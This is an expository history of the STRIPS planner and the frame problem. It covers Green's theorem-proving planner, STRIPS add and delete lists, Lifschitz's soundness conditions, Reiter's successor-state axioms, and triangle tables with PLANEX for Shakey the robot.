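# The STRIPS Planner of Fikes and Nilsson and the Frame Problem

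## Planning by theorem proving and the frame problem, 1969–1970

STRIPS (the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver) is a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) and published in 1971. A planning program takes a description of the current state of the world, a description of the actions an agent can take, and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Later planners mainly kept STRIPS's way of describing an action by a precondition, a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete, with the assumption that nothing else changes. That assumption was a practical answer to the frame problem, the difficulty of stating in logic, and reasoning with, everything that an action leaves unchanged. Researchers at SRI had met this problem in an earlier planner that Cordell Green built there on the idea that a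 program able to prove theorems can also plan, with nothing added.

### The robot and the logic

The planning was for a robot that Fikes and Nilsson (1993) describe in *STRIPS, a retrospective* as a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with touch-sensitive feelers, an optical range-finder and a television camera. The camera shook so much when the robot moved that the group named the robot Shakey. Shakey travelled through a set of rooms separated by walls and connected by doorways, with large boxes on the floor. It had no arm, so it could only push the boxes. A task might be to get a certain box to a certain place, and the planner had to work out which movements and pushes would achieve this, and in what order.

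A small table or list is enough to describe a position in a puzzle or board game. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) pointed out in *STRIPS* that a robot needs a great many facts about where it is, where the objects are and what bounds the open space. They wrote these facts in first-order predicate logic, mainly because programs for finding proofs in that logic already existed.

A predicate is a property or relation with blanks for the things it applies to. BOX(B1) means that B1 is a box, and AT(B1, b) means that B1 is at place b. Longer formulas join such statements with ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or"), ¬ ("not") and → ("if … then"). ∀x means "for every x", and ∃x means "there is at least one x". A world model is a set of formulas that describes one state of the world.

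Resolution, the proof method that SRI used, works by contradiction. The program adds the negation of the goal to the premises and rewrites every formula as clauses, which are alternatives joined by "or". When one clause contains a statement and another contains its negation, the program removes the pair and joins what remains into a new clause, filling in variables as needed to make the two match. If it produces an empty clause, the premises and the negated goal cannot all be true, so the goal follows from the premises.

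Resolution can prove that something is movable, ∃y MOVABLE(y), from the premises BOX(B1) and ∀x[BOX(x) → MOVABLE(x)]. The second premise becomes the clause ¬BOX(x) ∨ MOVABLE(x), and the negated conclusion becomes ¬MOVABLE(y). These two clauses resolve to ¬BOX(y), which resolves with BOX(B1) under the substitution y = B1 to give the empty clause, a contradiction. Something is therefore movable, and the substitution identifies it as B1.

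### Green's planner

Green's *The Application of Theorem Proving to Question-Answering Systems* (1969) described QA3, a program that stored facts as formulas and answered questions by proving them. When a proof established that an object existed, QA3 extracted the object from the proof. In *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (1969), Green used QA3 to produce plans.

AT(B1, b) holds only until somebody pushes the box. Green therefore used the situation calculus, a notation that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had developed. It adds a term to every changeable fact for the situation in which the fact holds (Green's word was "state"). AT(B1, b, s1) means that B1 is at b in situation s1. An action becomes a function from one situation to the next, so push(B1, b, c, s) denotes the situation that results from pushing B1 from b to c in situation s. The goal becomes the theorem that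 a situation with the desired property exists.

Green's first example has one object and three axioms:

AT(object1, b, s1)

∀s[AT(object1, b, s) → AT(object1, c, push(object1, b, c, s))]

∀s[AT(object1, c, s) → AT(object1, d, push(object1, c, d, s))]

The question is whether object1 can get to d, written ∃s AT(object1, d, s). Green attached an "answer literal", ANSWER(s), to the negated question. It plays no part in the inference and only records what the proof substitutes for s.

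| Step | Clause still to refute | Contents of ANSWER |
|---|---|---|
| Negate the goal | ¬AT(object1, d, s) | s |
| Resolve with the third axiom | ¬AT(object1, c, s) | push(object1, c, d, s) |
| Resolve with the second axiom | ¬AT(object1, b, s) | push(object1, c, d, push(object1, b, c, s)) |
| Resolve with the first axiom | nothing left | push(object1, c, d, push(object1, b, c, s1)) |

The last entry, read from the inside outwards, is the plan to push the object from b to c and then from c to d. This proof finds the final action first, but another search strategy might fill in the plan in a different order. Green had proved that the extracted answer is correct whichever strategy the prover uses.

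QA3 used the same machinery to solve the "monkey and bananas" puzzle (push the box under the bananas, climb on it, reach) and the Tower of Hanoi with three discs, and to write small computer programs. Several people at SRI wrote axioms for the Tower of Hanoi, and many of their versions led to no solution. In a version that worked easily, with 13 axioms, the program generated 98 clauses and kept 25, only 12 of which were irrelevant to the proof. That version used a single predicate for the contents of all three pegs, so the axiom for moving a disc between two pegs could include the unchanged third peg in the same formula, which cannot be done so neatly for a building full of boxes.

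### What the axioms leave out

In the pushing example each step depends on one fact, and the step before has just produced it. Most tasks are less obliging. Nilsson and Fikes give an axiom in Green's style for "goto", the action that takes the robot from one place to another, with ATR for the robot's own position:

∀x,y,s[ATR(x, s) → ATR(y, goto(x, y, s))]

If the robot is at x in situation s, it is at y in the situation that results from going from x to y. This is an effect axiom. Now suppose that box B1 is at b in the initial situation s0, and the robot goes from a to c. Anyone would take it for granted that B1 is still at b. The theorem prover has the formula AT(B1, b, s0), which concerns s0, and no formula about where B1 is in goto(a, c, s0). To conclude that the box has stayed put, it needs a further axiom:

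∀u,p,x,y,s[AT(u, p, s) ∧ OBJECT(u, s) → AT(u, p, goto(x, y, s))]

A frame axiom is a statement that a given action does not change a given kind of fact. For example, an object u that is at place p before the robot goes from x to y is still at p afterwards.

McCarthy and Hayes had met the difficulty in 1969 in an example about a telephone call, which Schubert (1990) retells in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*. They wrote down plausible axioms for looking up a number and dialling it, and hoped to prove that a person who did both would get into conversation. The proof failed because nothing in the axioms guaranteed that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number, so they added that as a hypothesis. They observed that with n actions and m changeable facts, one might have to write down mn such conditions, and they called this the frame problem. Schubert also quotes Hayes's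 later complaint that there ought to be some economical and principled way to state what an action changes without listing everything it does not change, yet there seemed to be none.

Frame axioms are not always true, so they cannot simply be written once and forgotten, however trivial they look. Green gave an axiom for pushing in which every object other than the one pushed stays where it is, but he noted that a pushed object may strike another and move it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* notes that moving an object does not change its colour, unless one moves it into a pot of paint.

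Philosophers including Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor later used the name "frame problem" for the wider question of how a mind knows which beliefs to update when it learns something new. A person revises the few beliefs that the new fact bears on and leaves the rest alone, apparently without checking each one for relevance. A compact notation for what pushing a box leaves unchanged would solve the logical problem for Shakey, but it would not explain how a mind identifies the relevant beliefs.

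### The cost of writing and the cost of proving

The logical problem comes with two costs, and a remedy for one need not touch the other.

One difficulty is the labour of writing the frame axioms. For a language with n changeable facts, Vo and Foo (2011), in *Reasoning about Action*, put it at n axioms for each action. SRI's later work with Shakey used ten operators, which are the planner's descriptions of actions, and four predicates for the changeable facts: AT for position, NEXTTO for adjacency, INROOM for the room a thing is in, and STATUS for whether a door is open. Each of the forty pairs of operator and predicate needs a frame axiom, even where the operator affects the predicate. Pushing one box changes AT for that box, for example, but an axiom must still state that the other boxes stay in place. If the planner also relies on negative facts, such as a box not being next to a door,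 the number may double. Another operator would add four axioms, and another predicate would add ten. This is more a nuisance than an obstacle for a robot in a few rooms, but it would be hopeless for a general store of common knowledge.

Frame axioms also add to the theorem prover's work. Suppose a plan needs, after its fifth action, a fact that held at the start. The proof must carry that fact forward five times, applying one frame axiom per action. Six such facts require thirty inferences, none of which describes a change in the world. Since the prover must search for a plan that succeeds, it may repeat this work for many candidates that fail.

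Bertram Raphael, who worked on the robot project with Green, distinguished the two problems. Raphael (1970) complained in *Research and Applications*, SRI's report to its sponsors for that year, of the "prodigious set of axioms" and, separately, of the effort needed to "drag along" unaffected facts from one situation to the next. In the abstract of *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables* (1970), he went further, writing that the prover must re-establish all unchanged properties of the world after every transition, even the irrelevant ones. This slightly overstates the problem. A proof that works backwards from the goal, like the one in the table, has to carry only the facts on which the plan depends. Nilsson and Fikes were more careful, saying that the position of a box needs a new proof if it matters to the rest of the solution. But the prover has no easy way to determine in advance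 which facts will matter.

Raphael's estimate for a simple robot shows how much of the work goes to facts that do not change. He assumed that a thousand elementary facts describe each situation, that six actions are plausible in any situation, and that a task takes four actions. The search may then visit about a thousand situations. A program that stored a complete description of each would hold around a million facts, although a typical action changes perhaps three. Storing only the changes would take about three thousand entries, plus the bookkeeping needed to track which of the original facts still hold.

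Raphael considered listing with each action the facts that it changes, but found that this could leave false derived facts in the model. Suppose box B2 is on top of box B1, and B1 is at place B. The program may have derived from these two facts that B2 is also at B, and stored the result. The robot then pushes B1 to C, and B2 moves with it. The list for "push" includes the position of B1 but not that of B2, so the model still places B2 at B. A list of direct changes is safe only if the program also records which facts it derived from which.

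Researchers at SRI also discussed other proposals. Richard Waldinger suggested collecting all the facts about a situation into one set and applying a single "world predicate" to it. The axiom for going somewhere would replace the robot's position in the set, with one variable standing for everything else, so no frame axioms would be necessary. However, the prover would have to match expressions containing sets of indefinite size, and it could draw fewer inferences from the facts because they would now be data instead of axioms. Raphael thought the practicality of the idea "open to serious question". He had more hope for a scheme that came from discussions with Fikes, Nilsson and others. In this scheme, each action had preconditions and results, and some preconditions were marked as transient, meaning that they might no longer hold after the action.

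The situation calculus gives every fact a new label after every action. Vo and Foo accept that this notation, with its explosion of situations, is responsible for part of the computational burden. In their view, however, the logical difficulty arises in any description of a changing world in logic, whatever the notation.

### Two faults in Green's method

For most of the year to October 1970, the SRI group could not experiment with Shakey because it was moving to a larger computer. Raphael used the time to assess QA3 as a planner. He judged it "extremely inefficient in all but the most trivial situations", with the frame problem as the major difficulty.

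Nilsson and Fikes, in a technical note of the same October, found two faults in Green's method. One was that it merged two largely unrelated searches. A planner must search among states of the world by applying operators to produce new states. It must also search for proofs within a single state, to determine whether an operator is applicable or the goal already holds. Green's prover combined both in a single search for a contradiction, guided largely by the form of the clauses. This left little room for using knowledge about robots and boxes to decide which action to try next. The result, they wrote, was "gross inefficiency". This fault would remain even if frame axioms added no work for the prover.

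Fikes and Nilsson thought the other fault, the need for frame axioms, was more serious. To fix both, they took the application of operators out of logic altogether. The theorem prover would answer questions about one world model at a time, and separate code would compute the next model by changing what the operator named and assuming that everything else still held. They did not present this as a solution in logic. There were no formal theories of default reasoning to appeal to, they recalled two decades later, "and we did not invent them." They were frustrated and needed a planner that worked, so they turned to representations that they themselves called ad hoc.

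## The STRIPS planner of 1971

### Operators and the update rule

A world model in STRIPS is a set M of formulas without situation terms, such as ATR(a) and AT(B1, b). An operator has a precondition P, a delete list D and an add list A. In the published paper of 1971, Nilsson and Fikes described two basic movements like this:

| Operator | Precondition P | Delete list D | Add list A |
|---|---|---|---|
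| goto(m, n): go from m to n | ATR(m) | ATR(m) | ATR(n) |
| push(k, m, n): push object k from m to n | ATR(m) ∧ AT(k, m) | ATR(m), AT(k, m) | ATR(n), AT(k, n) |

The letters k, m and n are parameters, which the program replaces with particular objects and places before it applies the operator. An operator is applicable to M if P follows logically from M. Applying it gives the new model

M′ = (M − D) ∪ A

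which is M without the formulas in D, together with the formulas in A. The deletion comes first, and the order matters. A delete list may contain a pattern such as INROOM(ROBOT, $), which removes every formula of that form, whatever stands in the place of $. If the program added the robot's new room before deleting, the pattern would remove the new room along with the old one.

The rule embodies what Fikes and Nilsson later called the STRIPS assumption, that an operator changes only what its add and delete lists name. Green's planner needed a frame axiom for the case where box B1 is at b and the robot goes from a to c. In STRIPS, the model {ATR(a), AT(B1, b)} becomes {ATR(c), AT(B1, b)}. AT(B1, b) remains because goto does not delete it. Nobody has to write an axiom about boxes staying put, and the theorem prover has nothing to infer. In *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, Schubert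 calls this the "sleeping dog" strategy.

In exchange, STRIPS loses the ability to reason directly about actions or histories, because it deals with a single state at a time and keeps actions out of the world model (Brachman and Levesque 2005). A STRIPS operator can only turn one model into the next, whereas a situation calculus theory can contain a statement about every action or one that compares two situations.

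The assumption also saved memory. Fikes and Nilsson expected initial models to contain hundreds of formulas, too many to copy at every step of a search. Most of these formulas described walls, doors and rooms, which no operator alters. The program therefore stored each formula once and defined every later model by two short lists of differences from the initial one. Before each proof, it marked the relevant model's formulas so that the prover could use only those.

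### Searching with unfinished proofs

Nilsson and Fikes used means-ends analysis to guide the search for a plan. They took the method from GPS (the General Problem Solver), an earlier program that searched for a difference between the present state and the goal and then for an operator to reduce it. Fikes had come to SRI from Carnegie Mellon, where GPS shaped much of the work on problem solving. A planner could instead apply every applicable operator to the initial model, and then do the same to each resulting model until the goal became provable, but with many operators the number of models soon becomes unmanageable.

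GPS used a table that matched differences to operators. STRIPS got its differences from the theorem prover, a version of QA3 that worked only within a single world model. The prover tries to derive the goal from the model. If it has not succeeded after a set amount of effort, the clauses of the unfinished proof serve as the difference. An operator is relevant if a formula on its add list would let the proof continue, and the operator's precondition becomes a new subgoal. Once the program can prove a subgoal, it applies the corresponding operator and returns to the previous goal in the new model.

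Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, illustrated this with a robot that must fetch a box from the next room. The initial model M0 contains six formulas:

INROOM(ROBOT, R1)

INROOM(BOX1, R2)

BOX(BOX1)

CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2)

CONNECTS(D2, R2, R3)

∀x,y,z[CONNECTS(x, y, z) → CONNECTS(x, z, y)]

The last formula makes every door usable in both directions. The goal G0 is ∃x[BOX(x) ∧ INROOM(x, R1)], which means that some box is in room R1.

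The two operators are GOTHRU and PUSHTHRU. GOTHRU(d, m, n) moves the robot through door d from room m to room n. Its precondition is INROOM(ROBOT, m) ∧ CONNECTS(d, m, n). It deletes INROOM(ROBOT, $) and adds INROOM(ROBOT, n). PUSHTHRU(b, d, m, n) does the same while pushing object b, so it also requires INROOM(b, m), deletes INROOM(b, $) and adds INROOM(b, n).

The prover negates the goal, which gives ¬BOX(x) ∨ ¬INROOM(x, R1), and resolves this with BOX(BOX1). That leaves ¬INROOM(BOX1, R1), and nothing in M0 cancels it. (The prover could also resolve the negated goal with the robot's own position, leaving ¬BOX(ROBOT), but no operator turns the robot into a box.) The missing formula is INROOM(BOX1, R1). PUSHTHRU has INROOM(b, n) on its add list, which matches if b is BOX1 and n is R1. STRIPS therefore selects PUSHTHRU(BOX1, d, m, R1), with the door and the starting room still open, and takes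 its precondition as subgoal G1:

INROOM(BOX1, m) ∧ INROOM(ROBOT, m) ∧ CONNECTS(d, m, R1)

In M0 the box is in R2, so m can be R2, and the rule about doors gives CONNECTS(D1, R2, R1), so d can be D1. The proof now lacks only INROOM(ROBOT, R2). GOTHRU can add that formula, and its precondition becomes subgoal G2:

INROOM(ROBOT, m) ∧ CONNECTS(d, m, R2)

This subgoal follows from M0 when m is R1 and d is D1. STRIPS applies GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2) and gets the model M1, in which it can prove G1. It then applies PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1) and gets M2, in which it can prove G0.

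| Model | Operator that produced it | Robot | Box | Provable in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | none | INROOM(ROBOT, R1) | INROOM(BOX1, R2) | G2 |
| M1 | GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2) | INROOM(ROBOT, R2) | INROOM(BOX1, R2) | G1 |
| M2 | PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1) | INROOM(ROBOT, R1) | INROOM(BOX1, R1) | G0 |

The other four formulas stay in the model throughout. Although STRIPS found the push first, it applied it last. In a longer search, an operator that looks relevant may end up anywhere in the plan.

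Fikes and Nilsson noted in 1993 that choosing operators by their add lists is only a rule of thumb, because it ignores the delete lists. An operator may add the formula that a proof lacks but delete another that the proof has already used.

### Three tasks

Nilsson and Fikes tested STRIPS on a world of four rooms along a corridor. The robot started in a room with three boxes and a light switch that was too high for it to reach from the floor. There were seven operators, including two for climbing on and off boxes. (Shakey could do neither, nor could it work a switch, so the light-switch task existed only on paper.)

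| Task | Operators in plan | Total time (s) | Theorem proving (s) | Nodes searched | Nodes on solution path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the light switch | 6 | 113.1 | 83.0 | 21 | 13 |
| Push three boxes together | 4 | 66.0 | 49.6 | 9 | 9 |
| Go to a place in another room | 5 | 123.0 | 104.9 | 12 | 11 |

Each node in the STRIPS search tree is a world model paired with a list of goals still to achieve. Few nodes lay off the solution path, so the search was well directed. Theorem proving took 73% to 85% of the running time, even though the prover no longer had to carry facts from one situation to the next. Fikes and Nilsson attached little importance to the absolute times because most of the program ran as interpreted code.

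The light-switch plan works, but two of its six steps are useless. The robot goes to a box, climbs onto it, climbs off, pushes it to the switch, climbs on again and turns on the light. To use the switch, the robot must be on a box, and that box must be next to the switch. The first climb meets one of these conditions, but the robot can push the box only from the floor, so it has to climb down. Nilsson and Fikes blamed the "depth-first" tendency of their search, which followed one line of subgoals a long way before trying another.

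Fikes and Nilsson compared STRIPS with Green's program on a simpler version of the box task, in which three boxes at three places had to be brought to one place. STRIPS easily found a plan of four operators. Green's program had failed to solve this version, although it had solved an easier one that needed only two operators. The comparison covered only one tiny problem, but it was the kind SRI had built the robot to solve.

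### True facts that do harm

The update rule is safe only if the delete lists include everything that stops being true. Suppose the robot is at a and the model contains the formula ¬ATR(c), which is true because the robot is not at c. Applying goto(a, c) deletes ATR(a) and adds ATR(c), but ¬ATR(c) stays because it is on neither list. The new model contains both ATR(c) and ¬ATR(c), which resolve immediately to the empty clause.

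Resolution proves a goal by finding a contradiction, and this model is inconsistent, so the prover can "prove" any goal. If the task was to bring three boxes together, STRIPS may report success after the robot has gone to c without touching a box. Every precondition is also provable, so every operator is applicable, including one that pushes a box from a place where there is no box.

In *Formalization of STRIPS in Situation Calculus*, a note written in 1985, McCarthy (2002) credits this observation to the logician Vladimir Lifschitz and calls the resulting instability a defect of STRIPS. Adding a true statement to an ordinary logical theory of the world can never make the theory inconsistent, but adding one to a STRIPS model can make the model inconsistent after the next action. This particular case is easy to repair by putting ¬ATR(n) on the delete list of goto, but whoever writes the operators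 must then foresee every formula that any model might contain.

The burden grows when an action has indirect effects, which follow from it through a general fact about the world. Lin (2003), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, gives the example of a large C program in which several pointers may refer to the same memory location, so that changing the value of one changes the values of the others. The principle fits in one sentence, but a STRIPS operator has to list every pointer affected. Logicians call deriving such effects from general rules the ramification problem.

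Fikes and Nilsson had a partial answer in 1971. They chose some predicates as primitive, such as AT and ATR, and required each delete list to cover all the primitive facts that an action might make false. They also required every other formula in the model to have a record of the primitive facts it depended on. For example, the program might derive NEXTTO(B1, B2) from the positions of two boxes. If the robot later pushes B1 away, the operator deletes only B1's old position. When the prover next tries to use NEXTTO(B1, B2), it checks the record, finds that a supporting fact has been deleted, and rejects the formula.

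Raphael had said that a list of direct changes would need this bookkeeping, but it does not solve his own example, in which box B2 sits on box B1 and moves with it. If AT is primitive, push must itself delete the position of B2 and of anything on top of B2. The bookkeeping also does not remove ¬ATR(c), which contains only a primitive predicate, so its removal depends on the delete list. In the three test tasks, the operators also deleted NEXTTO formulas explicitly.

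In 1993, Fikes and Nilsson called their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed". They credited Lifschitz with making the ideas precise many years after STRIPS.

### Lifschitz's conditions

In *On the Semantics of STRIPS* (1987), Lifschitz separated the formulas in the model from the world they describe. A state s is a way the world might be, and each formula is true or false in it. An action is a function f that takes a state to the state that results, and it may be undefined where the action is impossible. An atomic formula is a single predicate applied to particular objects, such as ATR(c), with no "not", "or" or "for every". A STRIPS system is sound if it meets these conditions:

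- Every formula in the initial model is true in the initial state, and every non-atomic one is true in all states.
- If an operator's precondition is true in a state s, the action f is possible in s.
- Every atomic formula that is true in s and not on the delete list is still true in f(s).
- Every formula on the add list is true in f(s), and every non-atomic one is true in all states.

Lifschitz's theorem is that in a sound system, the actions of any plan that STRIPS accepts can be carried out in order, and every formula in the final model is true in the resulting state. The proof goes one action at a time. Suppose that every formula in M is true in s. The precondition follows from M, so it is true in s and the action is possible. Every formula in the new model, (M − D) ∪ A, is then true in the new state, f(s). A formula from A is true there by the last condition. An atomic formula from M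 is true there because it was true in s and is not in D. A non-atomic formula from M is true in all states. The same argument applies to the next action.

A model is consistent if its formulas are all true in the same state. The formula ¬ATR(c) caused trouble because it is non-atomic and true only in some states. The rule that doors work in both directions is also non-atomic, but it may stay in the model because no action can make it false.

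A planner that allows only atomic formulas in its models and lists automatically meets the conditions on non-atomic formulas, because it has none. McCarthy explains that this works in practice because independent atomic facts can be added and deleted separately, so it is easy to tell what remains after a deletion. Most later planners accepted the restriction. However, a badly written operator can still produce a false model. In *Action Invariants and System Constraints in STRIPS*, Foo, Peppas and Zhang consider an action that moves block d from block f to the table but fails to delete on(d, f). The resulting model places d both on the table and on f. No two atomic formulas contradict each other, so the prover finds no inconsistency even though the model is false.

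With only atomic formulas, a model also needs another way to express that the robot is not at c. Under the closed-world assumption, any atomic fact missing from the model counts as false. ¬ATR(c) therefore holds only while ATR(c) is absent, and nothing has to be deleted when the robot arrives. But such a model must be complete, so it cannot state that a box is in R1 or R2 without specifying which. The first-order formulas of 1971 could.

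Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, proved a version of the theorem in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They needed it for a tool that checks plans written for PDDL, today's standard planning language, after they found that a widely used checker accepted some incorrect plans. Their update rule is the one from 1971, (s − D) ∪ A. Since they allow only atomic effects, they dropped Lifschitz's condition on non-atomic additions. But their preconditions may contain negations, so they added two conditions for negative facts. An atomic formula that was false must stay false unless the operator adds it, and one that the operator deletes without adding must become false.

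In the full formal text, *Semantics of AI Planning Languages*, Abdulaziz and Lammich also show that every well-formed PDDL problem in the part of the language they cover is sound, by defining each action as the change its lists make to the state. The proof therefore guarantees that a plan works in the world as the operators describe it, but observation is needed to check whether a real robot's push behaves like the operator "push".

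### Reiter's solution inside logic

Lifschitz explained when it is safe to update a model outside logic. Raymond Reiter showed how to get much the same economy inside the situation calculus, in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (1991), drawing on earlier ideas of Schubert and others. In the form that Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque give in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, each changeable fact F gets one successor-state axiom:

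Poss(a, s) → [F(x, do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(x, a, s) ∨ (F(x, s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(x, a, s))]

Here Poss(a, s) means that action a is possible in situation s, do(a, s) is the situation that results, and ↔ means "if and only if". The formula γ⁺ gives the conditions under which the action makes F true, and γ⁻ gives those under which it makes F false. F is true after the action exactly when the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false. The STRIPS update rule has the same form, since a formula is in M′ exactly when it is in A, or in M and not in D.

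If pushing is the only way to move an object, the axiom for position is

Poss(a, s) → [AT(u, p, do(a, s)) ↔ ∃m(a = push(u, m, p)) ∨ (AT(u, p, s) ∧ ¬∃n(a = push(u, p, n)))]

If a is goto, which is not a push, the axiom reduces to the statement that u is at p afterwards if and only if it was there before. This is the frame axiom that Green had to write by hand, and the same formula yields one for every other action that moves no objects. SRI's four changeable predicates would need four axioms of this form, plus statements that actions with different names are different, instead of forty frame axioms. γ⁺ can also depend on circumstances, unlike the fixed lists of 1971. In an example from Bacchus and colleagues, dropping an object breaks it only if it is fragile.

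Deriving these axioms requires assuming that the effect axioms cover every way an action can change F. This is very close to the STRIPS assumption, but stated explicitly as a premise about the world, and it fails for the same reason. Bacchus and colleagues warn that a general constraint, such as the rule that two blocks cannot each be on top of the other, may imply indirect effects that nobody has listed. Lin addressed this with a program that works out the indirect effects from the actions' direct effects and causal rules, then produces both successor-state axioms and STRIPS-style lists.

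Reiter's axioms greatly reduce how much has to be written, but they don't necessarily shorten the proofs. To find where a box is after five actions, a prover may still have to apply the axiom for AT five times, whereas STRIPS's current model already contains the box's location.

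## Triangle tables and ABSTRIPS, 1971–1974

The models that STRIPS produces while planning are only predictions, and the results often differed from them when Shakey carried out a plan. Fikes and Nilsson attributed these differences to faults in the world model, the robot's movements, or both. Most earlier problem-solving programs had dealt with chess, puzzles or theorems, where a move has exactly the effects described, so there was little earlier work on supervising a plan while a machine carries it out.

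The other difficulty was that search time grew steeply with the length of the plan. In tests that Fikes and colleagues published in 1972, STRIPS took about two minutes to find a plan of four operators and more than twelve minutes to find one of seven. It found no plan for a task that an extended version later solved with eleven operators. The extension relied on the same table that SRI used to supervise the robot.

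### The triangle table

After each action, a supervising program has to decide whether the rest of the plan will still work. To do this, it needs to know which facts the remaining steps depend on, and a triangle table records them. The world does not have to match the prediction in every respect, because most facts have no bearing on the plan. If the robot is fetching one box, it does not matter that another has moved a little. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) introduced the method.

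The plan for fetching a box from the next room has two steps, GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2) and PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1). Its table has a column for each operator, listing the facts that operator adds, and a column 0 for facts from the initial model. Each row except the last lists the facts that hold just before an operator is applied, and the last row lists those that hold at the end.

GOTHRU adds INROOM(ROBOT, R2), which goes into column 1, row 2. PUSHTHRU then deletes that fact, so column 1, row 3 is empty. PUSHTHRU also adds facts giving the new rooms of the robot and the box, which go into column 2, row 3. Column 0 holds the initial facts that STRIPS used to prove each precondition and, in the last row, the goal. A tick marks every fact that supports its row's proof.

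| Row | Column 0: initial model | Column 1: added by GOTHRU | Column 2: added by PUSHTHRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: before GOTHRU | ✓ INROOM(ROBOT, R1); ✓ CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2) | | |
| 2: before PUSHTHRU | ✓ INROOM(BOX1, R2); ✓ CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2); ✓ the rule that doors work both ways | ✓ INROOM(ROBOT, R2) | |
| 3: at the end | ✓ BOX(BOX1) | | INROOM(ROBOT, R1); ✓ INROOM(BOX1, R1) |

The robot also ends up in R1, but INROOM(ROBOT, R1) has no tick in the last row because the goal was only to get a box into R1.

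Kernel i consists of the ticked facts in row i and the rows below it, in columns 0 to i − 1. If they are all true, the plan will work from step i onwards. Kernel 1 is the whole of column 0, so it is a precondition for the entire plan. Kernel 2 requires that the robot and BOX1 are both in R2, that D1 connects R2 with R1, and that BOX1 is a box. Kernel 3 requires that BOX1 is a box and is in R1, which is what the goal needs.

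To see why a true kernel is enough, suppose kernel 2 is true. Row 2 then supplies everything PUSHTHRU requires. Applying PUSHTHRU makes the facts in column 2 true, and the only other fact row 3 needs, BOX(BOX1), was already in kernel 2. Kernel 3 is therefore true. In a longer plan, each step makes the next kernel true in the same way.

### Checking from the goal backwards

PLANEX, the program that supervised Shakey, looks for a true kernel after every action. It starts with the last kernel, which represents the goal, and works backwards. When it finds a true one, it carries out the corresponding step. Suppose that the robot has just tried to go through the door:

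| What PLANEX finds | Highest true kernel | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and box are in R2 | 2 | Pushes the box |
| Robot is still in R1, box is in R2 | 1 | Tries the door again |
| Somebody has moved the box to R1 | 3 | Stops, as the goal holds |
| Somebody has moved the box to R3 | None | Asks STRIPS for a new plan |

A supervisor that checked only the kernel for the next step would request a new plan in the second case and fail to detect in the third that the work was done. Checking backwards also corrects some of STRIPS's mistakes. PLANEX would have skipped the two useless steps in the 1971 light-switch plan, because the kernel for the push is already true when the robot first reaches the box.

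Each check requires a proof, so Fikes and colleagues tried to keep the number of checks small. Most cells of the table belong to several kernels, and PLANEX first checks the cell shared by the most still-possible kernels. The bottom cell of column 0, which contains BOX(BOX1), belongs to every kernel, so if BOX(BOX1) is false, PLANEX can abandon this plan after one check. Fikes and colleagues conjectured that no other order needs fewer checks on average, but they did not prove it.

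Fikes and Nilsson later acknowledged limits in the method. PLANEX treated the robot's sensor reports as correct, and it did not have the robot look again when a fact was uncertain. It also kept using the old plan when it could, on the assumption that planning takes a lot of computation, although a new plan from the unexpected state might have been shorter.

### Turning a plan into a MACROP

The box-fetching plan is useful only when BOX1 is in R2 and has to go to R1, so it is hardly worth storing as it stands. Fikes and colleagues stored a more general version, called a MACROP (short for macro operator), with parameters in place of the constants.

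Replacing each constant with a parameter can make a plan too general or not general enough. If the second operator could push boxes only from R2 into R1, the first would have to end in R2, so the stored plan would have to keep R2 as a constant. R1 is both the room where the robot starts and the room where the box ends up, so using one parameter for R1 would force these rooms to be the same, even though neither operator requires it.

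The program therefore begins by generalising too much. It gives every occurrence of a constant in column 0 its own parameter and fills in the operators with new parameters of their own:

GOTHRU(p11, p12, p13), PUSHTHRU(p14, p15, p16, p17)

Nothing yet connects p13, the room that the robot enters, with p16, the room from which it pushes. The program now repeats the original precondition proofs, step by step, with the new formulas. PUSHTHRU requires the robot to be in p16. The original proof got the robot's position from the fact that GOTHRU had added, which now reads INROOM(ROBOT, p13). The proof goes through only if p16 and p13 are the same, so the program makes them the same throughout the table. After the other substitutions, and with more readable names, the plan is

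GOTHRU(d1, r1, r2), PUSHTHRU(b, d2, r2, r3)

The robot goes from any room into an adjacent one and pushes an object from there into another room, which may be the room where it started.

Repeating the proofs restores what the preconditions need, but it can still leave false predictions about the result. For example, a plan that pushes BOX1 to LOC1 and then BOX2 to LOC2 has the general form PUSH(box1, loc1), PUSH(box2, loc2), and the last row of its table contains AT(box1, loc1) and AT(box2, loc2). If STRIPS later uses the same box for box1 and box2 but different places for loc1 and loc2, the table will show that box in two places at once.

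The error comes from copying the deletions of the original plan, in which the second push left BOX1 alone. When both pushes move the same box, the second deletes the location that the first added. The program therefore applies the delete lists again to the general table. Where a deletion depends on two parameters being the same, it makes the fact conditional:

box1 ≠ box2 → AT(box1, loc1)

The prover can now conclude that the first box is still at loc1 only if the boxes are different. If a later step relies on that fact, the program also adds box1 ≠ box2 to column 0 as a condition for using the plan.

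PLANEX used these general tables as well, fixing only the parameters that the goal determined. In one run, Shakey was to go through a second room into a third, but found a box blocking the door between them. PLANEX found other parameter values that made kernel 1 true again and sent the robot through a fourth room into the third, without a new plan from STRIPS.

### Planning with stored plans

The planning tests used a model of seven rooms, eight doors and several boxes, with about 160 formulas. Three of the ten operators moved the robot to an object, a door or a location, and three pushed a box to one of these. Two took the robot through a door, one alone and the other pushing a box. The last two opened and closed doors, which Shakey could not physically do.

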